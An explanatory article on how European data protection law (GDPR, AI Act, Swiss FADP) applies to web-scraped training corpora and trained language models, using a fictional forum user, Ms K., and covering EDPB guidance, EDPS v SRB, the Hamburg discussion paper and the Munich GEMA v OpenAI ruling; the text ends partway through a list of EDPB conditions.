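# Training data transparency and personal data protection under European law

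## What transparency asks for and what data protection law protects

Developers train AI models such as chatbots on very large collections of text, images and other material, much of it from the public web. The collection used to train a model is called its training corpus. Training data transparency means letting people outside the company know what the corpus contains. Scientists, authors, publishers and public authorities ask for it because a model's abilities, errors and blind spots depend largely on its training data.

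Data protection law partly conflicts with transparency. It governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and restricts who may collect, keep, pass on or publish it. A web corpus contains personal data about millions of people, few of whom know it is there. Opening the corpus to inspection lets outsiders check the developer's work, but it also makes those people's data public again. If the corpus stays closed, they have no sure way of finding out whether it includes their data.

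### How a web corpus is made

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give a detailed official account of the process. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on common guidance. Web scraping is the automated extraction and storage of material from publicly available websites. The guidelines are a draft from July 2026 and may still change. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, gave 30 October as the deadline for comments.

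The developer first decides where to scrape. In targeted scraping, it sets criteria, such as all pages in one language or all addresses ending in europa.eu. In untargeted scraping, a program called a crawler visits each page on a list of addresses and adds the links it finds there to the list. A short list can grow until it covers a large portion of the internet, and the EDPB warns that the developer may then have little idea whose data it is collecting. When deciding where to scrape, the developer can also exclude sources, such as sites whose operators object to scraping in a robots.txt file, a small text file with instructions for crawlers.

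The next step is extraction, in which the crawler copies the selected pages to the developer's storage. The developer then cleans them by removing duplicates and leftover page code and putting dates and numbers into a consistent format. It filters the pages again to remove low-quality ones, then organises the rest into a usable structure and stores them. Some developers skip most of these steps by using a dataset that another organisation has already scraped.

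Software then trains the model by cutting the text into short pieces, called tokens, and adjusting the billions of numbers that make up the model until it predicts well which token comes next. The finished model runs without the corpus, but it can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which is known as memorisation. Whether such a model itself contains personal data is a separate legal question. The EDPB notes that, with current technology, nobody can easily delete personal data from a model after training. Any personal data the developer fails to remove beforehand may therefore stay in the model permanently.

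Personal data get into the corpus because the sources are full of them. Public registers, news sites, social media, discussion forums and blogs consist largely of people writing about themselves and each other. People seldom delete what they wrote, so a crawl made today also brings in posts from many years ago. Filters help only partly, because they can recognise a telephone or social security number by its format, but a name or a sentence about an illness has no fixed format. Quality filters do not help either, since they look for badly written pages and a private remark can be well written.

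In a fictional case, a forum page from 2011 gives Ms K.'s name, her telephone number and a remark about her health. Years later, a developer's crawler follows a link to the page and copies it, and nobody tells her. A filter that detects personal data by its format could have caught the telephone number but would have missed the name and the remark. The remark is the most sensitive of the three details because health data is a special category of personal data, which EU law forbids processing unless an exception applies.

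### Describing, listing and opening a corpus

People who call for transparency want different things. At a minimum, a developer can describe the kinds of material in the corpus, the years and languages they cover, and their quantities. Companies that build products on a model need this description to judge the model's limits, and it gives the public a first idea of what the corpus contains. The public summary required by the AI Act is mainly such a description. For Ms K., it might amount to a line about forum posts from 2005 to 2023, which would give her almost no information and reveal nothing about her to others.

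A developer can go further and list its sources by dataset, website or individual page address. Rights holders press for this most, since a publisher has to know its articles are in a corpus before it can object or claim payment. The courts are only beginning to decide what publishers can claim. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, reports that in November 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, found that AI chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they draw on online articles to answer users in real time. The opinion does not bind the Court, and it concerns live answers, not training.

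Lists of sources also matter to the people whose data was used. Dehshiri (2025), in *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act*, gives the example of a summary that names x.com as a major source for 2021 to 2023. Someone who posted there in those years could reasonably suspect that the developer had used their posts, but could not prove it. A more detailed list would help more. The EDPB calls it good practice to give domain names and page addresses in searchable form, together with the date or period of collection. With such a list, Ms K. could look for the old forum thread if she remembered it. But a list this detailed can also expose people, since some addresses contain names and every address directs strangers to a page that may still be online.

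Finally, a developer can let others read, search or download the documents themselves. Researchers ask for this because they cannot answer many of their questions any other way. They may want to know whether a model's correct solution to a test problem was already in the corpus, how often a false claim appears there, or which passage a model is repeating. Ms K. could search for her own name and know for certain whether it appears. But an employer, an insurer or a former partner could run the same search, and the copy in the corpus would remain even if the forum had taken the page down.

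How much harm a disclosure does also depends on who receives it. Regulators need detail but not publicity, and the AI Act reflects this with two separate channels. Dehshiri describes a detailed, confidential channel, in which providers document the provenance and composition of their training data for the authorities, and a shallow public one, which omits page-level addresses and detailed breakdowns. An official who reads Ms K.'s page under a duty of confidentiality intrudes on her far less than a searchable website would. The weakness of this arrangement is that everyone else has to rely on the official's account.

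### Three laws and whom they bind

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers the whole European Economic Area. It mainly binds the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a developer that hires a scraping firm and tells it what to collect is generally the controller. If the firm scrapes for its own purposes and a developer later reuses the data, the EDPB considers each responsible for its own processing. The regulation applies to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each country has an independent data protection authority. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European seat takes the lead, and this is often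 the Irish one. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, that it had been engaging with several global technology companies on AI agents and related model training. Authorities can issue warnings, reprimands and orders, ban processing and impose fines.

The GDPR protects more than secrecy. It covers Ms K.'s page even though the page was open to anyone. One interest at stake, according to the EDPB, is people's control over data that they published for one purpose and a company then uses for another. The EDPB also warns of a chilling effect, in which people who feel watched may censor themselves. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which underlies the GDPR, makes data protection a right in itself. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that courts and authorities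 have to balance this right against others, such as freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and that the GDPR supplies the mechanisms for doing so.

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and it applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk with increasingly strict rules, and nine prohibited practices. Only one prohibition concerns scraping as such, and it covers indiscriminate scraping of the internet or camera footage to build facial recognition databases. Most of the rules that matter for a training corpus are duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models, such as large language models, that can serve many different tasks. These providers have had to document their training data and publish a summary of it since August 2025, with a transition period for older models.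 The Act binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these models, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Ms K. cannot invoke these duties herself because, as Dehshiri points out, they give individuals no rights or remedies. At most, she can use a published summary as evidence in a complaint under the GDPR.

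Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area and has its own Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP), whose revised version has been in force since September 2023. The FADP binds private persons, companies and federal bodies, while cantonal authorities follow cantonal law. It applies to data processing that has effects in Switzerland, even if the processing originates abroad. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner investigates breaches and can order a controller to change or stop its processing or to delete data, but cannot impose fines. Cantonal prosecuting authorities impose them, mainly on responsible individuals rather than companies. A Swiss developer that offers its model to people in the EU can be subject to the FADP, the GDPR and the AI Act.

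### How the AI Act and the GDPR fit together

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation that takes individual rights into account, whereas the GDPR establishes such rights directly. According to *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, June 2026), the privacy officer Stephan Geering told a conference in Dublin that transparency under the GDPR exists to let people exercise their rights, while in the AI context it can help build trust in the technology. A developer could therefore publish an exemplary description of its training data and still fail to tell Ms K. what she needs to know. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the conference slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, identifies further tensions, including one between collecting as little data as possible and building systems that benefit from large amounts of data.

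On paper, Article 2(7) of the AI Act settles which law prevails by leaving the GDPR intact. Without that clause, the usual rule would apply, and the later, more specific law would prevail over the earlier, more general one. But the clause does not specify how both laws can govern the same processing, which Wünschelbaum rightly treats as the decisive question in practice. He argues that the GDPR remains the framework and that duties from other laws count within it, where they can affect, for instance, which interests are legitimate or what people may reasonably expect. For a training corpus, this means that a developer's duty to publish a summary does not permit it to publish the documents. The AI Act makes one notable exception by allowing the use of special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has widened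 that permission.

The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, but the date has slipped repeatedly. Work was under way by the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* in October 2025. A month later Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, expected the text early in 2026, Andrews reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*. In January the EDPB and EDPS wrote in a joint opinion that the guidelines would come "later this year". In March Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that a draft for public comment would follow in the coming months. In June Roccia still thought a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

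There is no sign that even the draft had appeared by early December 2026. In September the EDPB announced final guidelines on a related question, the interplay of the GDPR with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The texts it adopted at its November plenary concerned South Korea and data transfers within groups of companies. Neither announcement mentions the AI Act guidelines, nor does Pliauškaitė's review of the month, published on 3 December. This does not prove that no draft had appeared, but one open for public comment would be hard to miss. It is also uncertain how much the guidelines will settle for training corpora. The topics that Pažereckaitė and colleagues listed include transparency, risk assessment, responsibility along the supply chain and bias detection, but training data has no separate heading.

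The GDPR may change before the guidelines arrive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider Digital Omnibus, which would amend several parts of the GDPR, including the rules on using personal data to develop AI. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and want to open personal data to AI training. The proposal has not yet passed, so the present GDPR still applies.

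## Deciding whether a corpus or a trained model contains personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If a developer could show that its corpus and its model contained none, it would need no lawful ground for using them and would not have to inform Ms K. or erase anything at her request. This is almost impossible to show for a corpus scraped from the web. A trained model is harder to classify. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Nobody can read a name in them, but a chatbot that runs on the model may produce one.

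### What makes information personal

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) split the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) GDPR into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether someone can identify that person. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

Information can relate to a person through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose or effect. The value of a house relates to the owner when a tax office uses it to set her taxes. When a taxi firm collects location data to plan routes, the data also relate to the drivers, because the firm could see when each of them takes a break.

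Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. A name usually identifies someone, but other details can too. The EDPB describes a street on which many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Mentioning the suit and the dog together is enough to identify that person. Text can identify people in the same way. If the only vet in a small town writes on a forum about her practice and her twins, her neighbours can identify her even if she doesn't give her name.

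An investigator with unlimited time could identify someone from almost anything, so the law considers only the means of identification that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use (Recital 26, in the explanatory part of the GDPR). The Court of Justice has ruled that a means does not meet this test if the law prohibits it, or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, making the risk of identification insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

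The EDPB reads this limit strictly. A company cannot rely on having no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also cannot rely on lacking the skill if it could easily hire someone who has it. A contract that forbids identification can support technical safeguards but does not count as a legal prohibition. Even a legal prohibition carries little weight if there is concrete evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make it easier to find and combine details scattered across public sources. Data that are anonymous today may therefore become personal later, and the GDPR would then apply to anyone still using them.

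### EDPS v SRB: personal for one holder, anonymous for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided whether the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union's official press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out the facts. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with a code replacing each commenter's identity. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled his decision. The Court of Justice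 then set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

The Court of Justice confirmed that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient cannot realistically find out who wrote a comment, the comment can be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal data for the sender. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) describes this as a relative approach to data protection law. The sender still has to meet its own duties. The SRB had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, the recipient, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, even if they were not personal data for Deloitte later.

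Another finding in the judgment matters more for web corpora. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. The EDPS therefore did not need to examine the content, purpose and effect of each comment before concluding that it related to its author, although the General Court had said it did. Forums and blogs consist largely of opinions, so a developer can hardly argue that a post about a film or a bus route is unrelated to its author, only that nobody can identify the author.

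The case arose under a separate regulation for the EU's own institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR and adds limits. A contractor that works on a client's instructions has to judge whether data are personal from the client's point of view, so a developer cannot make data anonymous by hiring a firm to clean them. If a company is reasonably likely to pass data on to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for that recipient and indirectly for the company too. Whether a published text contains personal data depends on what its most skilled likely readers could find out. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court considered what investigative journalists could discover. A corpus that anyone can download would be anonymous only if readers with similar skills were unlikely to identify the people in it.

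The EDPB has opposed the Commission's proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes.

### Singling out, linking and inferring

Since 2014, European authorities have tested supposedly anonymous data by trying to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. The draft guidelines keep these three tests and tighten their definitions. The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026).

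The criterion for singling out is now called "No Record Isolation". A record is everything in the data that is known to relate to the same individual, and a dataset fails the criterion if any record has a unique combination of values. A dataset is more likely to fail if it contains more about each person. For example, ten years of posts under one username form a single record, and two users are unlikely to have identical records.

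Linking, as Stephenson Harwood summarise the definition, means connecting a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very likely relates to the same individual. Whether this is possible depends on what other data exist. Answers to an opinion survey may be impossible to link if nobody has recorded them elsewhere and they include no demographic details. Forum posts can usually be linked while the forum is online, since anyone can search for a sentence from the corpus and find the original.

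The criterion on inference is the most useful one for AI models, because people use models to draw inferences. An inference counts against treating the data as anonymous only if it is specific and meaningful. It must concern a single identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and depend on the data being tested rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour". Someone could infer from this statement that Connor likes green, which is information about Connor, but the inference is based on information about the population at large, so the statement remains anonymous.

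The EDPB distinguishes the two kinds of inference with a comparison that it also expresses mathematically. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without John Smith's data, and A the process that turns a dataset into the supposedly anonymous result. If an observer can infer a fact about Smith equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference does not depend on his data. If the inference works only with A(D), that result contains information about him. For a trained model, A would be the training process, so a developer would have to train a second model without Smith's pages and check whether it could guess his illness just as well. Doing this for each person is too expensive with a large model, but the comparison provides a precise definition of what it would mean for a model to contain someone's data.

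Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis, because an isolated or linked record does not always identify a person. A controller may first test the data by assuming that every holder has every available means of identifying people and, if the data fail, then consider what each actual holder could do.

A web corpus seldom needs to be tested against the criteria for anonymity, because it usually contains names, email addresses or telephone numbers, and the EDPB says that a dataset with such details is plainly not anonymous. Removing them from most pages is not enough, since a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If some records remain personal and the developer does not handle them separately, the GDPR covers the entire dataset. Anonymising a corpus is itself processing of personal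 data, so a developer needs a lawful ground for doing it, even if the result is anonymous.

### When a trained model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that models built to provide personal data, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, can never be anonymous. For all other models trained on personal data, it left authorities to decide case by case whether the model is anonymous.

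The EDPB reasons that information from the corpus can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. The parameters may look nothing like the original text, but that does not matter if someone can still get the information out. The EDPB therefore asks authorities to consider the risk that someone might extract personal data directly from the model and the risk that someone might obtain them by prompting it, whether on purpose or by accident. Both risks must be insignificant for every person whose data went into training, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used.

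An output filter, which blocks certain content in a model's answers, can reduce the personal data people obtain by prompting. It doesn't stop someone who has the weights from running the model without the filter. The EDPB therefore expects different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and for one available to an unknown number of people, who may use unknown methods to extract personal data.

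A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. Authorities can look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data before training, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any single record. They can also ask for the results of simulated attacks, such as attempts to make the model repeat its training data, to reconstruct those data from the model, or to find out whether a given person's data were in the corpus (membership inference). The EDPB cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty.

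The French data protection authority (CNIL) follows this approach in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*. It considers that the GDPR applies when people can extract personal data from a model, or obtain them unintentionally, by means reasonably likely to be used. The CNIL (2025) has also published recommendations on carrying out and documenting the analysis.

### Hamburg's case that language models store no personal data

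Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models store no personal data at all. The paper was controversial from the start, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information bases its argument on tokens, the pieces into which software cuts the training text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also appear in unrelated words. According to the Commissioner, the model holds only numbers that express how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does in certain contexts. The Commissioner contrasts this with the data in earlier Court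 of Justice cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which each pointed to a particular person or their property. A token does not, and in the Commissioner's view the relationships between tokens do not either. The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a corpus from a model the way a key restores the whole of an encrypted text.

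The Commissioner knew that researchers had extracted training data from models but doubted that this changed the legal position. A model might produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. Extraction usually requires a targeted attack, which takes expertise and time and might be illegal in Germany. To check whether an output reproduces training data or is made up, the attacker also needs the original data, which developers rarely publish. Extracting and verifying the data might therefore require disproportionate effort.

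If the Commissioner is right, people have no right of access, correction or erasure against the model itself, and a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. The GDPR still applies to training and to a chatbot's prompts and answers. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The fact that individual tokens mean nothing alone is a weak argument against the presence of personal data. Letters also mean nothing alone, yet a text file can contain personal data because of how its letters are arranged. The test is whether someone can recover the statement about a person. The EDPB makes essentially this point when it says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection and software has to extract it.

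The argument from effort is stronger, and the new draft guidelines partly support it. The EDPB describes someone who tries to infer the salaries of all employees in an organisation but succeeds for only one, without being able to tell which, and so identifies nobody. Likewise, a user who receives ten plausible statements about a stranger, one of them true, has learned little. But the argument fails if the user can check which statement is true. A colleague may recognise it, or the original page may still be online. The argument also fails if the model outputs personal details in reply to ordinary questions.

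Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has taken a different position, stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Language models with and without personal data* (Vischer, 2024), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, takes an intermediate position. It assesses whether a model contains personal data from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and see the answers. This approach fits well with the Court's later ruling in EDPS v SRB, because the same model could be anonymous for a company that uses it behind a strong filter and personal for one that holds the weights.

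### Memorised lyrics before the Munich court

A copyright case has since tested the factual side of the dispute. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two companies of the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries. On 11 November 2025 the court largely agreed. It was convinced that the lyrics were contained in the models behind ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o and could be reproduced from them, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

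*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found two separate infringements, one in the model and one in its answers. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training material but not the copy that remained in the model. The court rejected OpenAI's defence that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to CMS, it was enough that the model could output them in recognisable form.

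The evidence included token probabilities, which were often close to 100 per cent for the memorised passages, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A passage of 50 tokens therefore comes out right about once in 200 attempts if each token has a probability of 90 per cent, but about 60 times in 100 if each has a probability of 99 per cent. A model that merely writes good German in the style of a songwriter would not have token probabilities this high throughout a text, because it has many plausible words to choose from at each step.

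The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, in a case about six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, formats that discard part of the original and still hold a copy. The comparison answers Hamburg's point about encryption, at least for copyright, because a copy need not be complete to count. A British court had taken the opposite view of an image model in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. Neither Munich ruling was final at the end of July, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), and OpenAI's appeal was pending.

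The rulings do not settle whether a trained model contains personal data under the GDPR. Copyright law requires a recognisable copy of a work, while data protection law requires information about an identifiable person that someone can realistically obtain. In the OpenAI case, the court also dismissed the claim closest to personal interests, which concerned altered lyrics attributed to the real authors. Still, the case undermines the assumption that extracting training data requires an elaborate attack.

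### How likely a model is to retain one person's details

Famous song lyrics are an easy case of memorisation because they appear on many web pages and so recur often in the training data, whereas a remark on an old forum may appear only once. Larger models memorise more personal data than smaller ones, but none memorises all of its training data.

*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and the guidance of data protection authorities on this question. It concludes that models can leak personal data from training, verbatim or approximately, but that the corpus does not reliably show what a particular model has retained. Training software draws and orders the data at random, and a model has limited capacity, so it may not memorise a given record. Two models trained on the same corpus can therefore memorise different records. A model can also produce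 a statement about someone that appears nowhere in its corpus, by inventing it or inferring it from other facts.

In the most mature method for measuring leakage, a developer inserts invented pieces of information, called canaries, into the corpus before training and then tests the trained model for traces of them. Because the canaries are random, a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same logic applies to real data. A blind guess at a seven-digit telephone number has a one in ten million chance of being right, so a model that repeatedly gives the correct number has almost certainly retained it or has access to a source.

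Canaries have drawbacks for deciding individual cases. Only someone who controls the training can insert them, and Grasshoff and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the design of the canaries and prompts. Canaries also measure a model's general tendency to leak, which is weak evidence about any one person's data. Measuring a single record's influence on a model remains an unsolved problem. The EDPB's test requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the corpus, and developers currently have no method to establish this person by person for a large language model. They can only make it plausible through careful filtering, training methods that limit memorisation, and broad testing.

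### Ms K.'s page in the corpus, the weights and an answer

The copy of Ms K.'s forum page in the corpus is personal data, and the remark about her health belongs to a special category. The page is still personal data without her telephone number as long as it includes her name. If the developer removes the name as well, anyone can still search the web for the wording of the remark and find the original page. If the forum has gone offline and no archive has kept it, a short and commonplace remark might be anonymous on its own. The GDPR would still apply to the corpus because it would contain other people's data.

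Whether the weights contain personal data depends on what someone could extract from them. If the crawler copied a single page once, probably nobody could recover Ms K's name and illness from the weights. The risk would be higher if several sites had copied the page. Opinion 28/2024 requires the developer to show that the risk is insignificant, for her and for everyone else, which is harder if the developer has published the weights. Without such evidence, an authority can refuse to accept that the model is anonymous, even though nobody has shown that it contains anything about Ms K. On the Hamburg view, the weights contain no personal data, however many sites copied the page.

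If a chatbot answers a question about Ms K. by naming her illness, all the authorities agree that the answer is personal data. This holds even if the statement is false, because it is still about her. However, the answer does not prove that the weights contain the remark. The illness may have been a guess, the user may have pasted the forum page into the prompt, or the software may have found the page through a live web search. The model is the likely source only if the same details appear again without the pasted page or a web search, and are too specific to be a guess.

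## Finding a lawful ground for collecting and training on personal data

A web corpus almost always contains personal data, so a developer needs a lawful ground under Article 6 GDPR before scraping the web or reusing a dataset that someone else scraped. Article 6 offers six grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. In its draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping, the EDPB observes that private companies training generative AI often rely on legitimate interest, and that the other grounds are less likely to apply. According to the CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, public authorities can use legitimate interest only for activities that their specific tasks do not strictly require, such as managing their staff.

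### Why consent is nearly excluded

Consent has to come from the person herself, for a specific purpose, before the processing starts. To get it from Ms K., a developer would have to find her name among billions of pages and contact her about fifteen years after the forum page appeared. It would also have to copy the page before it could learn that she is on it. The EDPB concludes that consent is most probably not available to scrapers, since they have no direct relationship with the people concerned and can rarely identify all of them.

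A developer also cannot infer consent from the fact that the data are online. People who post their data on an open web page have not thereby agreed to scraping, and some people do not know that their data are there. A missing robots.txt file is not consent either. The site's operator decides whether to have one, and that decision can hardly express the wishes of everyone the site's users mention.

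Consent is workable for small collections, for example when a company pays people to record sentences for a voice model. Requiring consent for personal data from the open web would in practice ban the use of that data, which is why the political dispute is almost entirely about legitimate interest.

### The developer's interest and its need for the data

A developer can rely on legitimate interest only if its interest is legitimate, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

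An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. In Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority requested, the EDPB gave examples such as developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud and improving the detection of threats to an information system. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot list every later use, so the EDPB recommends that it describe the objective of the development instead, for instance whether this is commercial or scientific. Few developers will fail to meet these conditions.

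Necessity is harder to establish, and the developer has to ask whether the processing will serve its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. The principle of data minimisation similarly limits personal data to what the purpose requires. It does not forbid training on very large volumes of data, according to the EDPB, but the developer has to leave out personal data that the model does not need, and has to assess which data that is before scraping begins.

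The developer should first consider synthetic data, which are artificial records that software generates to stand in for real ones. If it still needs real data, it should set precise collection criteria and list what its sources contain. It should exclude categories of data it doesn't need, such as bank transactions or location data, and entire sites that hold a lot of vulnerable people's data, such as social networks used mainly by minors. Where feasible, after collection it should replace real data with synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise what is left.

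No single page is necessary in this sense. A model would be just as good without Ms K.'s forum thread, but developers can fairly say that it would probably be much worse without any text by or about people. The EDPB avoids this problem by applying the test mainly to the collection criteria. It considers that narrowing these criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial. A company that crawls everything it can reach therefore has to explain why a narrower crawl would not have been enough. The draft does not specify how much quality a developer must give up before the alternative stops being "equally effective", and developers and authorities are likely to disagree.

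### Weighing the developer's interest against the person's

The third condition, the balancing test, decides most cases. The EDPB counts control over one's own data, freedom of expression and dignity on the person's side. It is particularly concerned about people who write anonymously, because someone could use a model, especially one connected to web search, to identify them. More private data weighs more heavily against the developer. Location and financial data can weigh heavily even though they are not special categories, and so can data about children. The scale of the scraping and the difficulty of removing anything from a trained model also count against the developer.

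Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB thinks people who made their data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. It gives the examples of two content-sharing platforms. The first is free to access, does not prohibit scraping, and tells users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect developers to train on their uploads. The second blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and states that it does not allow AI training on user data, so its users cannot be said to expect it. Most websites fall somewhere between these two examples.

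The 2011 forum page is one of them. Anyone could read it, which helps the developer's case. But few people posting in 2011 could have foreseen large language models, and the EDPB stresses that people cannot be assumed to expect every use by every company. It also matters who wrote the page. If a former friend posted Ms K.'s name, number and illness, Ms K. did not make them public herself, so the rule of thumb does not apply to her.

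A developer that would fail the balancing test can still add safeguards to reduce the impact on people. It can skip pages that require a login, or directories in which anyone can look up a private address. It can set a cut-off date, and a cut-off at 2015 would exclude Ms K.'s page. It can replace names with placeholders, remove duplicate pages so that the model memorises less, and keep a list on which people can refuse collection in advance. The EDPB gives the example of a company that gathers public voice recordings to sell a voice generator and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. That company cannot rely on legitimate interest. In the EDPB's other example, a company that builds a text model will generally pass the test if it uses only freely accessible material that people manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation and problematic outputs,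 makes it easier for people to exercise their rights, and clearly names its sources in a public privacy policy.

### Openness as a safeguard

The last item in that example shows that transparency also matters in data protection law. Among the safeguards that can tip the balance in a developer's favour, the EDPB lists publishing information about the collection as widely as possible and an up-to-date list of the scraped websites. A developer that conceals its sources therefore loses one argument that its training is lawful. Someone who finds a forum she once used on a published list can act before the next crawl or ask the developer to remove her data. Outsiders can also check whether the developer kept to its own criteria.

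The strength of this argument is less clear. The EDPB says that a measure counts as an extra safeguard only if the law does not already require it. Yet a developer that cannot inform people individually must already publish a precise indication of its sources, as complete as it can reasonably make it. The same list of websites thus appears in the guidelines as both a duty and a safeguard. A developer would have a stronger argument if it did more than the minimum, for example by updating the list after every crawl and advertising it outside its own website. The EDPB also says that a developer cannot create expectations simply by announcing what it does.

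This reasoning supports openness about sources and methods, but not publication of the documents themselves, because publishing them would be a separate act of processing that needs its own justification.

### Health data and the search engine ruling

The remark about Ms K.'s health raises a further problem. Article 9 GDPR bans the processing of special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so a developer needs one in addition to its ground under Article 6. The most promising exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. It could apply if Ms K. described her illness under her own name on an open forum, but not if somebody else did. A crawler cannot distinguish these cases, and the developer usually finds out that it has collected health data only afterwards, if at all. On a strict reading,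 nearly every broad crawl of the web would therefore be unlawful.

The EDPB looks to *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a September 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice, for a way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them, some of which concerned criminal proceedings or religious and political matters. The Court held that search engines are not exempt from the prohibition, but that it applies only within the framework of the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks, but need not examine the whole web in advance.

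The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to scraping for AI training under four conditions:

- the processing resembles a search engine's in relevant respects;
- the developer collects the sensitive data only incidentally, without intending to;
- it is difficult or impossible to establish whether such data are present, and so to prevent their collection;
- the developer takes measures, within its powers, to prevent their dissemination.

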